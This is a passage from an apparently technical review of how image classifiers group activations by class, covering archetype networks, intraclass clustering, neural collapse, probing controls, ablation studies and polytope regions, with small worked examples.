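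The predictions from different layers usually agreed. They agreed less for images altered to fool the network, and Lee could use this to detect them. Closeness to stored patterns may therefore predict answers well for ordinary images but less well for unusual ones.

### Networks built to match patterns

Some networks match their input to stored patterns by design. A Hebbian network strengthens the connection between two units whenever they have the same state in an example. *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks* (2021) studies whether such a network can recover original patterns, which it calls archetypes, from noisy copies. If a copy $s$ lists the state, either +1 or −1, of each of the network's $N$ units, the connection between units $i$ and $j$ is

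$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} s_i\,s_j$$

where the sum covers every copy of every archetype. An archetype is stable if the network stays in that pattern once it has reached it.

Let $p$ be the probability that a unit in a copy has the same state as in the archetype. If $p$ is close to ½, the copies are almost pure noise, and the number of copies needed to store a single archetype grows as $1/(2p-1)^2$. When the number of archetypes is a fixed fraction of the number of units, the number of copies needed grows as $1/(2p-1)^4$, because the other archetypes interfere. Reducing $p$ from 0.6 to 0.55 therefore requires about 4 times as many copies in the first case and 16 times as many in the second.

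Real images of the same class vary in more ways than noisy copies of a single pattern would. *Supervised Hebbian Learning* (2022) tested a network with one archetype per class, which classified 75% of MNIST images and 63% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly. Accuracy rose to about 95% and 84% when the network divided each class into subgroups and stored an average for each. *anchor vector optimization*, an article on a personal website, also describes a digit classifier that compares each image with several archetypes per digit.

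These networks show that matching can work for classifying images, especially with several patterns per class. But their designers built the comparison into them, so they are not evidence that an ordinary MLP classifies images this way.

### High scores without typical activations

Artificial images can test the idea of typical activation patterns in a way that ordinary test sets cannot. Feature visualisation creates such images by changing an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen unit, such as the output unit for a class. If a network classified images only by their closeness to typical patterns at every layer, an image with a very high class score should have activations like those of natural images of that class.

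*Prototype Generation* (2023) describes experiments in which Geirhos and colleagues compared a network's activations for natural images with its activations for feature visualisations of the same class. For each layer, they used a rank correlation to measure whether the same units were relatively active. They found a disparity between the two sets of activations. A network can therefore give an image a high class score without having the activations typical of that class. This is evidence against the idea that the network matches activations to a class pattern at every layer, but the output layer could still do so, since it depends only on the last hidden layer.

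## Variation inside a class

At layer 1 of the four-point network, class A has two subgroups, and the patterns (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) describe them exactly. The class mean is (1, 1, 0, 0), which hides the subgroups and is a pattern no input can produce.

The nearest-class-mean rule still classifies all four images correctly, so its success with one pattern per class does not show that each class has only one typical pattern. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), which studies classifiers built from class means, distinguishes two quantities that explain this. The first is the class radius, which measures how much a class varies overall, and the second is the fraction of that variation along the direction of a given class mean. In the example, class A varies only along (1, −1, 0, 0), which is at right angles to both class means. The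 fraction is therefore zero, and the variation within class A, though large, does not make its images easier to confuse with class B.

Researchers have looked for subgroups in real networks either by clustering a layer's activations or by training networks on broad labels and checking whether they separate narrower classes.

### Groups found by clustering activations

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) group images with similar activations at one layer, without using labels. They usually replace each convolutional channel with its average over the image, so that an object's position matters less. They then divide each unit's values by its largest absolute value and apply HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and does not require the number of clusters in advance. Each group must contain at least five images.

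In the first layer of a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the 1s formed three groups: upright, leaning left and leaning right. A single pattern for the digit would average over all three. Training may have had little to do with these groups, since 1s with different tilts already cover different pixels.

A group can also include several classes. Bäuerle and colleagues followed a set of dog photographs through a CIFAR-10 network. Many of them belonged to a group of assorted animals in the first convolutional layer and to a group of animal heads in the second. They did not form a group of dogs until the output, where the group also included a misclassified bird and a misclassified horse. A typical pattern in an early layer may therefore correspond to something other than a class.

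In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) look for subgroups within one class at a time. They compute the correlation between a layer's responses to each pair of images, then use spectral clustering to place similar images next to each other in the correlation table. Subgroups, which they call latent subclasses, appear as blocks of high correlation. Their examples include whole and cut apples and different kinds of mushroom.

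Latent subclasses can activate different units and still be classified the same way, because an output unit in a fully connected layer can add up evidence from many units. Layer 2 of the four-point network does this by adding the outputs of units 1 and 2.

Less common members of a class can be harder to classify. In GoogLeNet, the four channels most relevant to strawberries at one layer responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and roughly triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries and greyscale photographs of strawberries did not activate the channel for red objects, and the network often misclassified them. These are individual examples from an interactive tool, so they do not show how common latent subclasses are.

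### Subclasses and accuracy on new images

In *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, Carbonnelle (2022) measured subgroups in more than 500 trained networks. Some of his experiments used the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, each with five subclasses. The flowers superclass, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. He trained networks to predict only the superclass, then measured how well they distinguished the subclasses, an ability he calls intraclass clustering.

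One of his measures is the selectivity of a unit for a subclass:

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{sub}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sigma_{\text{sub}} + \sigma_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's weighted sum before the ReLU, computed separately over the images of the subclass and over the other images in its superclass. For each subclass, Carbonnelle averaged the selectivity of the 30 most selective units in the network, then took the median over all subclasses.

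Another measure, which doesn't require subclass labels, is the standard deviation of a unit's weighted sum within a class divided by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. For one unit and class, this ratio was 2.47, so the unit varied far more within that class than across the dataset.

Carbonnelle varied eight training settings, including the learning rate, the width of the network and data augmentation, which alters the training images. Nearly all the networks had training accuracy close to 100%, but their test accuracies differed widely. He used the Kendall coefficient to compare the networks' ranking by each measure with their ranking by test accuracy. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. He calculated the coefficient separately for each setting and averaged the results. The table gives the averages for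 residual networks trained on the superclasses.

| What the measure captures | Kendall coefficient |
|---|---|
| Whether the predicted probability of the superclass drops less between two images of the same subclass than between images of different subclasses | 0.48 |
| Selectivity of single units for subclasses | 0.71 |
| Separation of subclasses in a layer's activations (silhouette score) | 0.70 |
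| Spread of single units within a class, relative to the whole dataset | 0.73 |
| Spread of distances between images within a class, relative to the whole dataset | 0.73 |

A coefficient of 0.73 means that the network with more intraclass clustering was also more accurate in roughly 87% of comparisons, ignoring ties. Measures of sharpness, which capture how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights, had coefficients of only 0.37 to 0.47 on the same networks.

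The coefficients probably overstate the connection. Carbonnelle looked for measures that correlate with test accuracy and made some choices, such as using a median instead of a mean, because they improved the correlation. Data augmentation might also increase both intraclass clustering and accuracy without one causing the other. He acknowledges that the causal claim rests on correlations and informal arguments. *Intraclass clustering* (2021), which uses four measures, also concludes that intraclass clustering is crucial to how well networks classify new images.

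Intraclass clustering rose with training accuracy in the first few epochs and again around epoch 150, when Carbonnelle lowered the learning rate. The difference in clustering between networks with high and low test accuracy appeared mostly early in training. In one network, a unit gradually separated rockets from the other images in their superclass, although no label identified rockets. Most subclasses had no unit this selective.

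These results need not conflict with the finding by Göring and colleagues that networks do better on new images when images of the same class have similar on/off patterns. In MLPs trained on SVHN, they measured what share of a training image's five nearest neighbours, by on/off pattern, had the same label. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with test accuracy. An image's five nearest neighbours can all share its class even if the class consists of several distant groups. Göring and colleagues also added a penalty during training, but it pushed apart all images of the same class, including those in the same subgroup, so that experiment doesn't show that separate subgroups reduce accuracy.

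### How a unit comes to prefer part of a class

Carbonnelle also looked for the cause of intraclass clustering in MLPs with a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. He trained one on MNIST with two labels, one for the digits 0 to 4 and the other for 5 to 9. He trained another on artificial data with two classes, each containing 15 known clusters.

Carbonnelle monitored 50 units and examined the ten with the largest output weights. Each unit increasingly separated the clusters of one class, as clusters that activated it strongly came to activate it more and those that activated it weakly came to activate it less. He calls this a winner-take-most mechanism. Some units distinguished clusters of the same class more strongly than clusters of different classes.

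The way images train a unit suggests an explanation. At first, most images of a class push the unit's activation in the same direction. Once the network classifies the easy images correctly, their errors shrink, and difficult images that resemble the other class have more influence and push the activation the other way. A cluster that activates the unit strongly has many images that can counter this push, but a cluster that activates it weakly has few, because images that leave a ReLU unit off do not change its incoming weights. The unit gradually stops responding to the weaker cluster, and other units with different starting weights can respond to that cluster instead.

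The timing fits this explanation. On the artificial data, the clusters began to separate at around the sixth training step, when the difficult images' share of the total error caught up with the easy images' share. The effect disappeared when Carbonnelle removed the ReLU, used a single hidden unit or reduced the noise in the data. With each of these changes, test accuracy was between 80% and 84%, compared with 96.1% for the original network. The experiments do not show whether the same mechanism produces subgroups in deeper networks.

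### How subgroups merge in later layers

If different units respond to different parts of a class, a later layer can merge the parts by giving those units similar weights. Hoyt and Owen followed the two kinds of Fashion-MNIST bag through ResNet50, a residual network pretrained on ImageNet. They drew t-SNE maps of the test images at 16 of its 177 layers. Up to layer 49, the two kinds of bag formed widely separated clusters. By about layer 91 the clusters had connected, and around layer 163 or 173 they appeared to have merged.

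Merging the two kinds of bag did little harm to classification, since the network labelled 983 of the 1,000 test bags correctly. Training does not reward the network for keeping them apart. But its last hidden layer may no longer contain the information needed to reuse it for sorting bags by type.

The maps cannot show whether a layer's activations differed between the two kinds of bag. Hoyt and Owen first reduced each layer's activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, which could have removed a small but consistent difference.

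The four-point network shows how much depends on a small difference. Layer 2 maps both images of class A to (2, 0), so no later layer can tell them apart. Now suppose that layer 2 multiplies the outputs of units 2 and 4 by 0.9 before adding them:

| Class | Input | Layer 2, equal weights | Layer 2, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| A | (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) |
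| B | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.8) |

With unequal weights, the ratio of within-class to between-class variability falls from 2 at layer 1 to about 0.006 at layer 2. By Rangamani and colleagues' threshold, the classes have clearly collapsed. But a linear probe could separate the two images of class A perfectly, because their first values are 2 and 1.8.

In Carbonnelle's networks, the two measures that compare variation within a class with variation across the dataset generally rose with depth but dropped sharply just before the output layer. The measures that compare subclasses only with the rest of their superclass did not drop there. The superclasses became compact, but their subclasses could still be distinguished on a smaller scale.

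### What survives neural collapse

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether subclasses survive neural collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it reached neural collapse. To recover the original classes, they applied t-SNE to the last hidden layer's activations for each pair separately, then split each pair into two clusters with k-means. They then trained a linear probe to predict the resulting ten clusters.

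The probe correctly classified more than 93% of the test images into the original ten classes, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The original labels were used only to match the ten groups to the ten classes. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

Early in training, the images formed ten clusters that matched the original classes, and these subclasses drew together in pairs only later. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each class into two labels, giving 20 in total. The activations again formed ten clusters at first. Even at the end of training, images from the two halves of a class remained closer to each other than to images of other classes.

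Airplanes and dogs look very different, so these pairs may exaggerate how distinct subclasses stay within ordinary classes. When Yang and colleagues trained on the natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles mixed with motorcycles, but both stayed separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs also mixed with lobsters. Subclasses separated better when the superclasses were random combinations. On the paired CIFAR-10 classes, subclasses stayed distinct in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks.

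Yang and colleagues also proved a related result for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data in four clusters, two per label. Under certain conditions on the data and starting weights, gradient descent leaves examples from the same cluster much closer together than examples from different clusters with the same label.

More recent work describes networks that keep variation within classes because they never reach neural collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the pseudo-inverse measure of variability in a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and in a language model on two text datasets. The measure fell in the first few epochs, then stayed roughly constant for the rest of a normal training run. On every dataset, its values for training and held-out examples differed by at most a factor of ten.

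*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that learns to match images of organisms with their taxonomic names. Variation within a species remained after extensive training, in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The same arrangement occurs at layer 1 of the four-point network. Unlike an ordinary classifier, BioCLIP 2 learns from names that already reflect how species are related, and it has many more species than the 768 dimensions of its activation vectors. Both differences may matter here.

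### Several patterns per class

One reply to this evidence is that a class can have several archetypes. The 1s in Bäuerle and colleagues' MNIST network might have three, one for each tilt. *Supervised Hebbian Learning* found that classifiers designed to compare images with stored patterns work better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST when they store several patterns per class. But if a class can have any number of archetypes, the idea no longer makes a falsifiable prediction.

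Clustering algorithms do not settle the number of groups. K-means requires the experimenter to choose it. HDBSCAN sets it automatically, but when Bäuerle and colleagues gave it more images from a CIFAR-10 network's fully connected layer, it generally found more groups, partly because the minimum group size stayed at five. A type of image that occurs twice in 1,000 images is too rare to form a group, but 5,000 images would contain about ten. The number also depended on how the researchers summarised each channel. At an early layer of Inception v3, images with artificial white backgrounds formed three groups when the researchers used only the average, and mostly one group when they added the standard deviation.

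A less arbitrary method is to choose the number of archetypes that gives the shortest complete description of the activations, an idea known as minimum description length. Suppose that a class has $n$ images and a layer has $d$ units. Listing every on/off pattern takes $nd$ bits. With $m$ archetypes, the description must instead contain the archetypes, the archetype that each image belongs to, and the units at which each image differs from its archetype. If images differ from their archetypes at a fraction $p$ of units, independently of one another, the total is approximately

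$$md + n\log_2 m + nd\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For an invented class of 1,000 images and a layer of 100 units, the full list takes 100,000 bits. The archetypes might give these totals:

| Archetypes | Share of units that differ | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 72,300 |
| 10 | 10% | 51,200 |
| 100 | 8% | 56,900 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 110,000 |

Ten archetypes give the shortest description here. With 100, the images fit slightly better, but the extra archetypes add more length than the better fit removes. With 1,000, every image is its own archetype, and the description is longer than the original list of images.

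Mouton and Davel's pattern counts suggest that archetypes would shorten the description much more in some layers than in others. In the last layer of their MNIST networks, a few common patterns covered most images. In the first layer, there would be almost as many archetypes as images if each archetype had to match exactly. Approximate archetypes could still shorten the description there, but only if images of the same class differ at few enough units.

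An experimenter should also check the archetypes on images that weren't used to choose them. If adding archetypes keeps improving the fit to the original images but not to new ones, the extra archetypes describe individual images. If the best number of archetypes keeps growing with the dataset, there is no fixed set of typical patterns to find. In the extreme case of one archetype per training image, comparing a new image with the archetypes is nearest-neighbour classification, which works without assuming that classes have typical patterns.

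## Whether class groups explain how the network computes

If the 4s and the 9s form separate clouds at the fifth layer of an MLP, that is not enough to conclude that the layer recognises digits. The separation might come partly from the measuring tool, as when a probe learns a distinction that the activations barely contain. The later layers might ignore the separation. Or the clouds might have formed because of something that merely accompanies the shape of a digit, such as the thickness of the pen. The clouds look the same in each case, and each possibility needs a different experiment to test it.

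### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is a trained classifier, so part of its accuracy may come from its own training. Researchers who study language models have examined this problem most closely. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags, from the activation vector that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag. They call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

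| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe learns almost any tags it is given, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo organises words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A depth profile based on probe accuracy alone may therefore be misleading.

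The method does not carry over directly to images. Words recur, so a word memorised in training can appear again in the test set, but each MNIST image occurs only once. If every image had its own random label, any probe would classify about 10% of new images correctly. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to use them elsewhere. For image classifiers, testing on new images already excludes simple memorisation, and the untrained baseline measures how much a probe can achieve with random features. A closer equivalent would be to assign the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at random to 20 labels and compare the result with that for the 20 real superclasses.

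*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for being quite unlike the real task. It points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in a control task, so a lookup table is the best solution. The paper proposes altering the activations instead of the labels and measuring how much information about the property disappears. According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent.

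In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the proposed probing method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success with random tags comes from the probe alone, since any tagging is easier to learn when the activations clearly identify each word.

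Selectivity remains a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes that are directions in a language model's activation space, each calculated as the difference between the mean activations of two sets of examples. It goes beyond the selectivity check by using two baselines, one that randomises the labels and one that randomises the direction. The paper divides each comparison by the spread of its own baseline, because the two baselines differ more in spread than in average.

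The spread of the random directions' scores matters because it determines whether a gap is large or small. If a direction scores 0.70 and the random ones average 0.50, the gap is ten times a spread of 0.02 but only twice a spread of 0.10. The line between two class means in an image classifier is the same kind of direction, and the same two baselines would suit it.

### Information that a network carries but does not use

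Even a perfectly controlled probe doesn't solve the second problem, which Belinkov describes as a disconnect. The experimenter trains the probe on stored activations from the already trained network, without using the network's own answers. The probe's accuracy therefore shows what information the activations contain, but not whether the network uses it.

In the four-point network with unequal weights, for example, layer 2 maps the two images of class A to (2, 0) and (1.8, 0). A probe can tell them apart, but the network outputs A for both. If we replace the 1.8 with 2, the probe can do no better than guess, and the network's answers stay the same. Larger networks also carry distinctions that are not in their labels, such as the subclasses that Carbonnelle measured.

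Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this directly in work that Belinkov reviews. They trained language models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property, so a network can evidently pick up information that its task doesn't require.

To find out whether a network uses a distinction, an experimenter can remove it and watch the output. If $w$ is the direction that a linear probe uses, the following step deletes everything along it:

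$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

At layer 2 of the original four-point network, the probe's direction is $(1, -1)$. The formula turns both $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ into $(1, 1)$. The network can then no longer separate the classes, so it relies here on the direction the probe found.

Results from language models are mixed. Belinkov describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who repeatedly trained linear probes and deleted their directions. They found that removing an easily probed property could have little effect on the model's performance. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted the activations in the direction that improved a probe for whether a verb is singular or plural. The model then did better on sentences designed to test this, though its general performance hardly changed. The two results concern different properties and different models, so both can be correct.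 Belinkov also cites work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that models tend to base their predictions on properties that are easy to extract. Easy readout is therefore a reason to suspect that a network uses a property, but a removal experiment is still needed to test whether it does.

Removing a concept can also give misleading results. If the deleted direction carries other information that the network needs, accuracy falls even if the network doesn't use the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that probes can't dependably detect or remove concepts.

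In image classifiers, the class information that can be read from a layer most closely matches what the network uses at the last hidden layer, because the output scores are weighted sums of that layer's activations. If 4s and 9s differ along $w_4 - w_9$, the difference between their output weight vectors, that difference affects how the network chooses between them. But differences at right angles to all the output weight vectors don't affect any score, even if they separate the classes cleanly.

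### The same groups from a different computation

Even if the groups are real and the output depends on them, they can form in more than one way. For example, suppose we give each image in the four-point data a third value, a marker $m$, which is +1 for both images of class A and −1 for both images of class B. The original network ignores $m$ and computes its two final activations from $x$ and $y$. A second network ignores $x$ and $y$ and has only two hidden units, ReLU($2m$) and ReLU($-2m$).

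| Input $(x, y, m)$ | Class | Original network | Marker network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, +1) | A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, −1, +1) | A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, −1, −1) | B | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 1, −1) | B | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1, −1) | altered image | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

The two networks produce identical final activations on the four ordinary images, and they have the same probe accuracy, neighbour agreement, GDV, adjusted Rand index and number of on/off patterns. More images of the same kind would not distinguish them, as long as the marker always agrees with $x$ and $y$. Telling them apart requires breaking this agreement, most simply by changing $m$ and leaving the rest of the image alone. The original network then still classifies the image as A, while the marker network classifies it as B.

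In networks this small, the weights also show whether a network uses $m$, since the original network's weights on $m$ are all zero. The depth profiles also differ, because the marker network needs only one hidden layer, but that difference alone would not show what either network responds to.

A real network could use both sources. Suppose its final activations are the sum of the original network's, weighted by $a$, and the marker network's, weighted by $1-a$. The four ordinary images still produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) for any $a$, but the altered image produces $(2a,\ 2-2a)$. With $a = 0.7$ this is (1.4, 0.6). The answer is still A, but its lead over B shrinks from 2 to 0.8. An experimenter who records only the answers would wrongly conclude that the marker plays no role.

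Photographs contain many features besides the object itself that could indicate its class. If ships in CIFAR-10 usually appear with water, a network could group ship images tightly by background colour. Testing whether the grouping depends on the ship or the background requires images of ships without water.

### Groups that survive while answers change

Several teams have intervened on units inside small classifiers. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters from old Japanese texts. The network has three convolutional layers with 64 filters each and two fully connected layers of 512 units. It correctly classified 99.0% of the digits, 91.2% of the clothes and 95.3% of the characters.

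Meyes and colleagues ablated units by setting their incoming weights and biases to zero, which made the ReLU units output 0. In convolutional layers, they ablated whole filters. Ablating a small share of a layer barely changed the accuracy, so they mostly ablated half the layer. They repeated this 100 times with different random halves and averaged the loss for each class.

In the MNIST network, removing units impaired recognition of 7s most and 3s least, even though a map of the raw images separated both digits equally well. How distinct a class looks was therefore a poor predictor of how much the removal would affect it. Meyes and colleagues suggest that recognizing 7s may require more units, or that the network may represent 3s more redundantly, so that the remaining units can compensate.

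The network for Japanese characters gave the most relevant result. When Meyes and colleagues ablated its first convolutional layer, accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points for one character and by only 0.4 for another. They then mapped every layer with UMAP and computed the neighbourhood hit, the score that Rauber and colleagues had used. The ablation hardly changed this score in the hidden layers, and the misclassified images stopped forming separate clusters only at the output.

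If this is right, the hidden layers still grouped the characters after the ablation, but the remaining weights no longer turned the groups into the correct answers. That would be strong evidence that good grouping is not enough for correct classification. However, the score is an average over ten classes, so it would have fallen by only about three points if the damage had scattered 31% of one class and spared the rest. The maps also introduce distortions. A score for the damaged class alone, computed from the activation vectors, would show whether that class stayed grouped.

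Meyes and colleagues also looked for populations of units that work together. They mapped all 17,280 units of each network, placing units close together if they responded similarly to the test images. They then coloured the map in three ways: by how active each unit was for an example image, by how strongly it preferred one class, and by how much its ablation reduced accuracy on one class in particular. Each colouring produced clusters, but the clusters did not coincide. The units most active for an image of trousers were often not the units that preferred trousers, and neither set matched the units whose ablation most reduced accuracy on trousers. In the Fashion-MNIST network, more than twice as many units preferred trousers as preferred pullovers, and ablating certain units improved accuracy on pullovers.

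### Units that prefer one class

The common measure of a unit's preference comes from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, calculate a unit's average activation for each class and define its class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average over the other classes. The value is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one. (This has nothing to do with the selectivity of a probe.)

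If a network used such units to recognise classes, ablating the most selective ones should do the most harm. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and measured how much the error on test images increased. In an MLP with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the less selective channels tended to matter more. In ImageNet networks, too, selective channels were no more important than others.

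A unit that carries a little information about every class is informative but gets a low selectivity score. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they used mutual information, which does count such units. They also found that batch normalisation made channels less selective but more informative overall.

Single-unit ablation can miss a computation the network depends on when more than one unit performs it. In the four-point network, all four units in layer 1 have a selectivity of 1. Without unit 1, the image (1, 1) produces (0, 0) at layer 2 and the network cannot classify it, so the unit is essential for that image. Replacing unit 1 with two identical copies whose outgoing weights are half as large does not change what the network computes. But ablating one copy still leaves (1, 0) at layer 2, and the answer is still A, so both copies appear unimportant.

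*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that later experiments, which ablated many units together, suggested a mild benefit from selectivity. The paper also points out that ablation can only show what a finished network depends on, not whether training had to produce selective units.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises class selectivity, so that they could set its level while the network learned. Networks trained against selectivity could still do the task, and in some cases selectivity reduced their performance. In follow-up work, they found that increasing selectivity made networks more robust to images altered to fool them, while reducing it made them more robust to natural disturbances.

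*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) followed selectivity during training and concluded that it is important for learning in the first epochs. Leavitt and Morcos had mostly applied their penalty at full strength from the start and did not track when selectivity matters. Selective units may help a network start learning even if a trained network can do without them.

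A layer can group classes perfectly without selective units, so none of this counts against class groups themselves. Suppose we add 9 to both activations at layer 2 of the four-point network. Class A then lies at (11, 9) and class B at (9, 11). All distances stay the same, so the grouping is equally tight, but each unit's selectivity drops from 1 to 0.1. The experiments of Morcos and colleagues and of Leavitt and Morcos undermine the idea that a network recognises a class through units reserved for it. They don't settle whether it uses the position of the whole activation vector.

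### A rule recovered from the weights

A public challenge shows what a fuller explanation involves. The organiser supplied a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits that a secret rule had divided into two classes. Contestants had to find the rule and explain how the network computed it. They had the network, the images without their secret labels, and one picture of a 1 as a hint. They also knew that the rule was simple and that the network's output matched it on 95.58% of the test images.

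A team that solved the challenge in 2023 began with a kind of plot common in research on class groups. They used PCA to project the activations of a 200-unit layer onto two dimensions. The points formed a V, with the images that the network assigned to class 0 around the corner and those it assigned to class 1 further out along both arms.

The plot showed that this layer had nearly finished the classification, but the team had to examine the weights to learn what the arms meant. The output depends on the difference between the two output units, so subtracting one output unit's weights from the other's gives each hidden unit's contribution to the choice. All the hidden units that mattered pushed toward class 1. The layer contained no evidence for class 0, and the network assigned images to that class by default.

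The team then generated images that strongly activated each unit. Many showed a 1, and many others showed its negative, a dark 1 on a bright background. The first kind of unit produced one arm of the V and the second kind the other. This suggested a rule. Multiply each pixel of the image by the corresponding pixel of the hint picture minus 0.5, and add up the products to get a similarity $s$. The image belongs to class 0 if

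$$-17{,}305 < s < -7{,}762$$

and to class 1 otherwise. In words, class 1 contains the images that are clearly like a 1 and those that are clearly unlike it. The rule agreed with 96.2% of the network's answers.

This kind of agreement would not distinguish the original four-point network from the marker network, so the team also tested what happened when they disabled units. They first set units to zero, which was misleading because some units made a negative contribution to class 1 even when they had detected nothing. Zeroing those units pushed almost every image into class 1. The team then set each unit to its lowest value over the dataset instead. Disabling the 31 units for the negative this way reduced accuracy on images resembling the negative to 50%, which is chance, but left images resembling a 1 almost unaffected. Disabling the 48 units for the 1 had the opposite effect.

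In a final test, the team replaced all 200 activations at once. Each unit the team considered useful received the value it had for another image that, according to the proposed rule, should make no difference to that unit. The other 121 units received values from random images. Between 93% and 94% of the network's answers stayed the same, leaving about 6% of its behaviour unexplained.

This network does match images against typical patterns, much as the archetype idea proposes. But the patterns are a digit 1 and its negative, which both belong to class 1, and class 0 has no pattern. Because class 1 has two arms, its mean probably lies between them, away from most of its images. Comparing the two class means would have shown a real difference between the classes but would not have revealed the rule. The hint and the simplicity of the rule also contributed to the success. An ordinary digit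 classifier has to separate ten classes, and nobody knows in advance that a short rule exists.

### Regions with one formula each

Grouping inputs by their on/off patterns connects groups with computation more generally, because all inputs that share a pattern throughout a ReLU network go through the same linear formula. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that these inputs form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. The network therefore divides its input space into many such regions, each with its own formula.

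Two networks with identical final groups can have completely different regions. In the four-point network, the lines $x = y$ and $x = -y$ cut the plane into four wedge-shaped regions. In the region on the right, where $x$ is larger than $|y|$, units 1 and 3 are on. Layer 2 computes $(x+y,\ x-y)$ there, so A's score exceeds B's by $2y$, and the network answers A in the upper half and B in the lower half. The other regions are divided in the same way, so each contains inputs with both answers. The four images lie on the borders between regions. The marker network has a single border, at $m = 0$, and each of its regions has one answer.

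*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes regions as the basic unit for explaining networks. Black and colleagues argue that it is incomplete to treat a vector's direction in activation space as its meaning and its length as the intensity of that meaning, as many researchers do. When they scaled up GoogLeNet's activations for a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, the network's classification changed to cheetah. Lee's library of stored patterns, which compares only directions, would have treated the original and scaled vectors as the same. In the region view, the classification changed because scaling can move a vector into another region, where a different formula applies.

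Neighbouring regions differ in the state of one unit, so their formulas are usually similar. Black and colleagues therefore predict that a trained network has more borders between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They measure the density of borders by counting the units whose on/off state differs between two images and dividing by the distance between the activation vectors. For the two layers of the four-point network, two neighbouring images of different classes differ at four units and are 2 apart, which gives a density of 2. The images of one class differ at two units and are 2.83 apart, which gives a density of 0.71.

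In GoogLeNet, the density of borders was higher between classes when the network was trained, but not when its weights were random. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues suggest that early layers contain many borders for lines and curves that have little to do with the class.

The evidence for another prediction is weaker. If dense borders mark where a direction changes its meaning, the network's answer should change mainly where borders are dense. When Black and colleagues scaled activation vectors down toward zero, the vectors crossed a dense shell of borders about halfway. But when they scaled the vectors up, the answer often changed in places with few borders.

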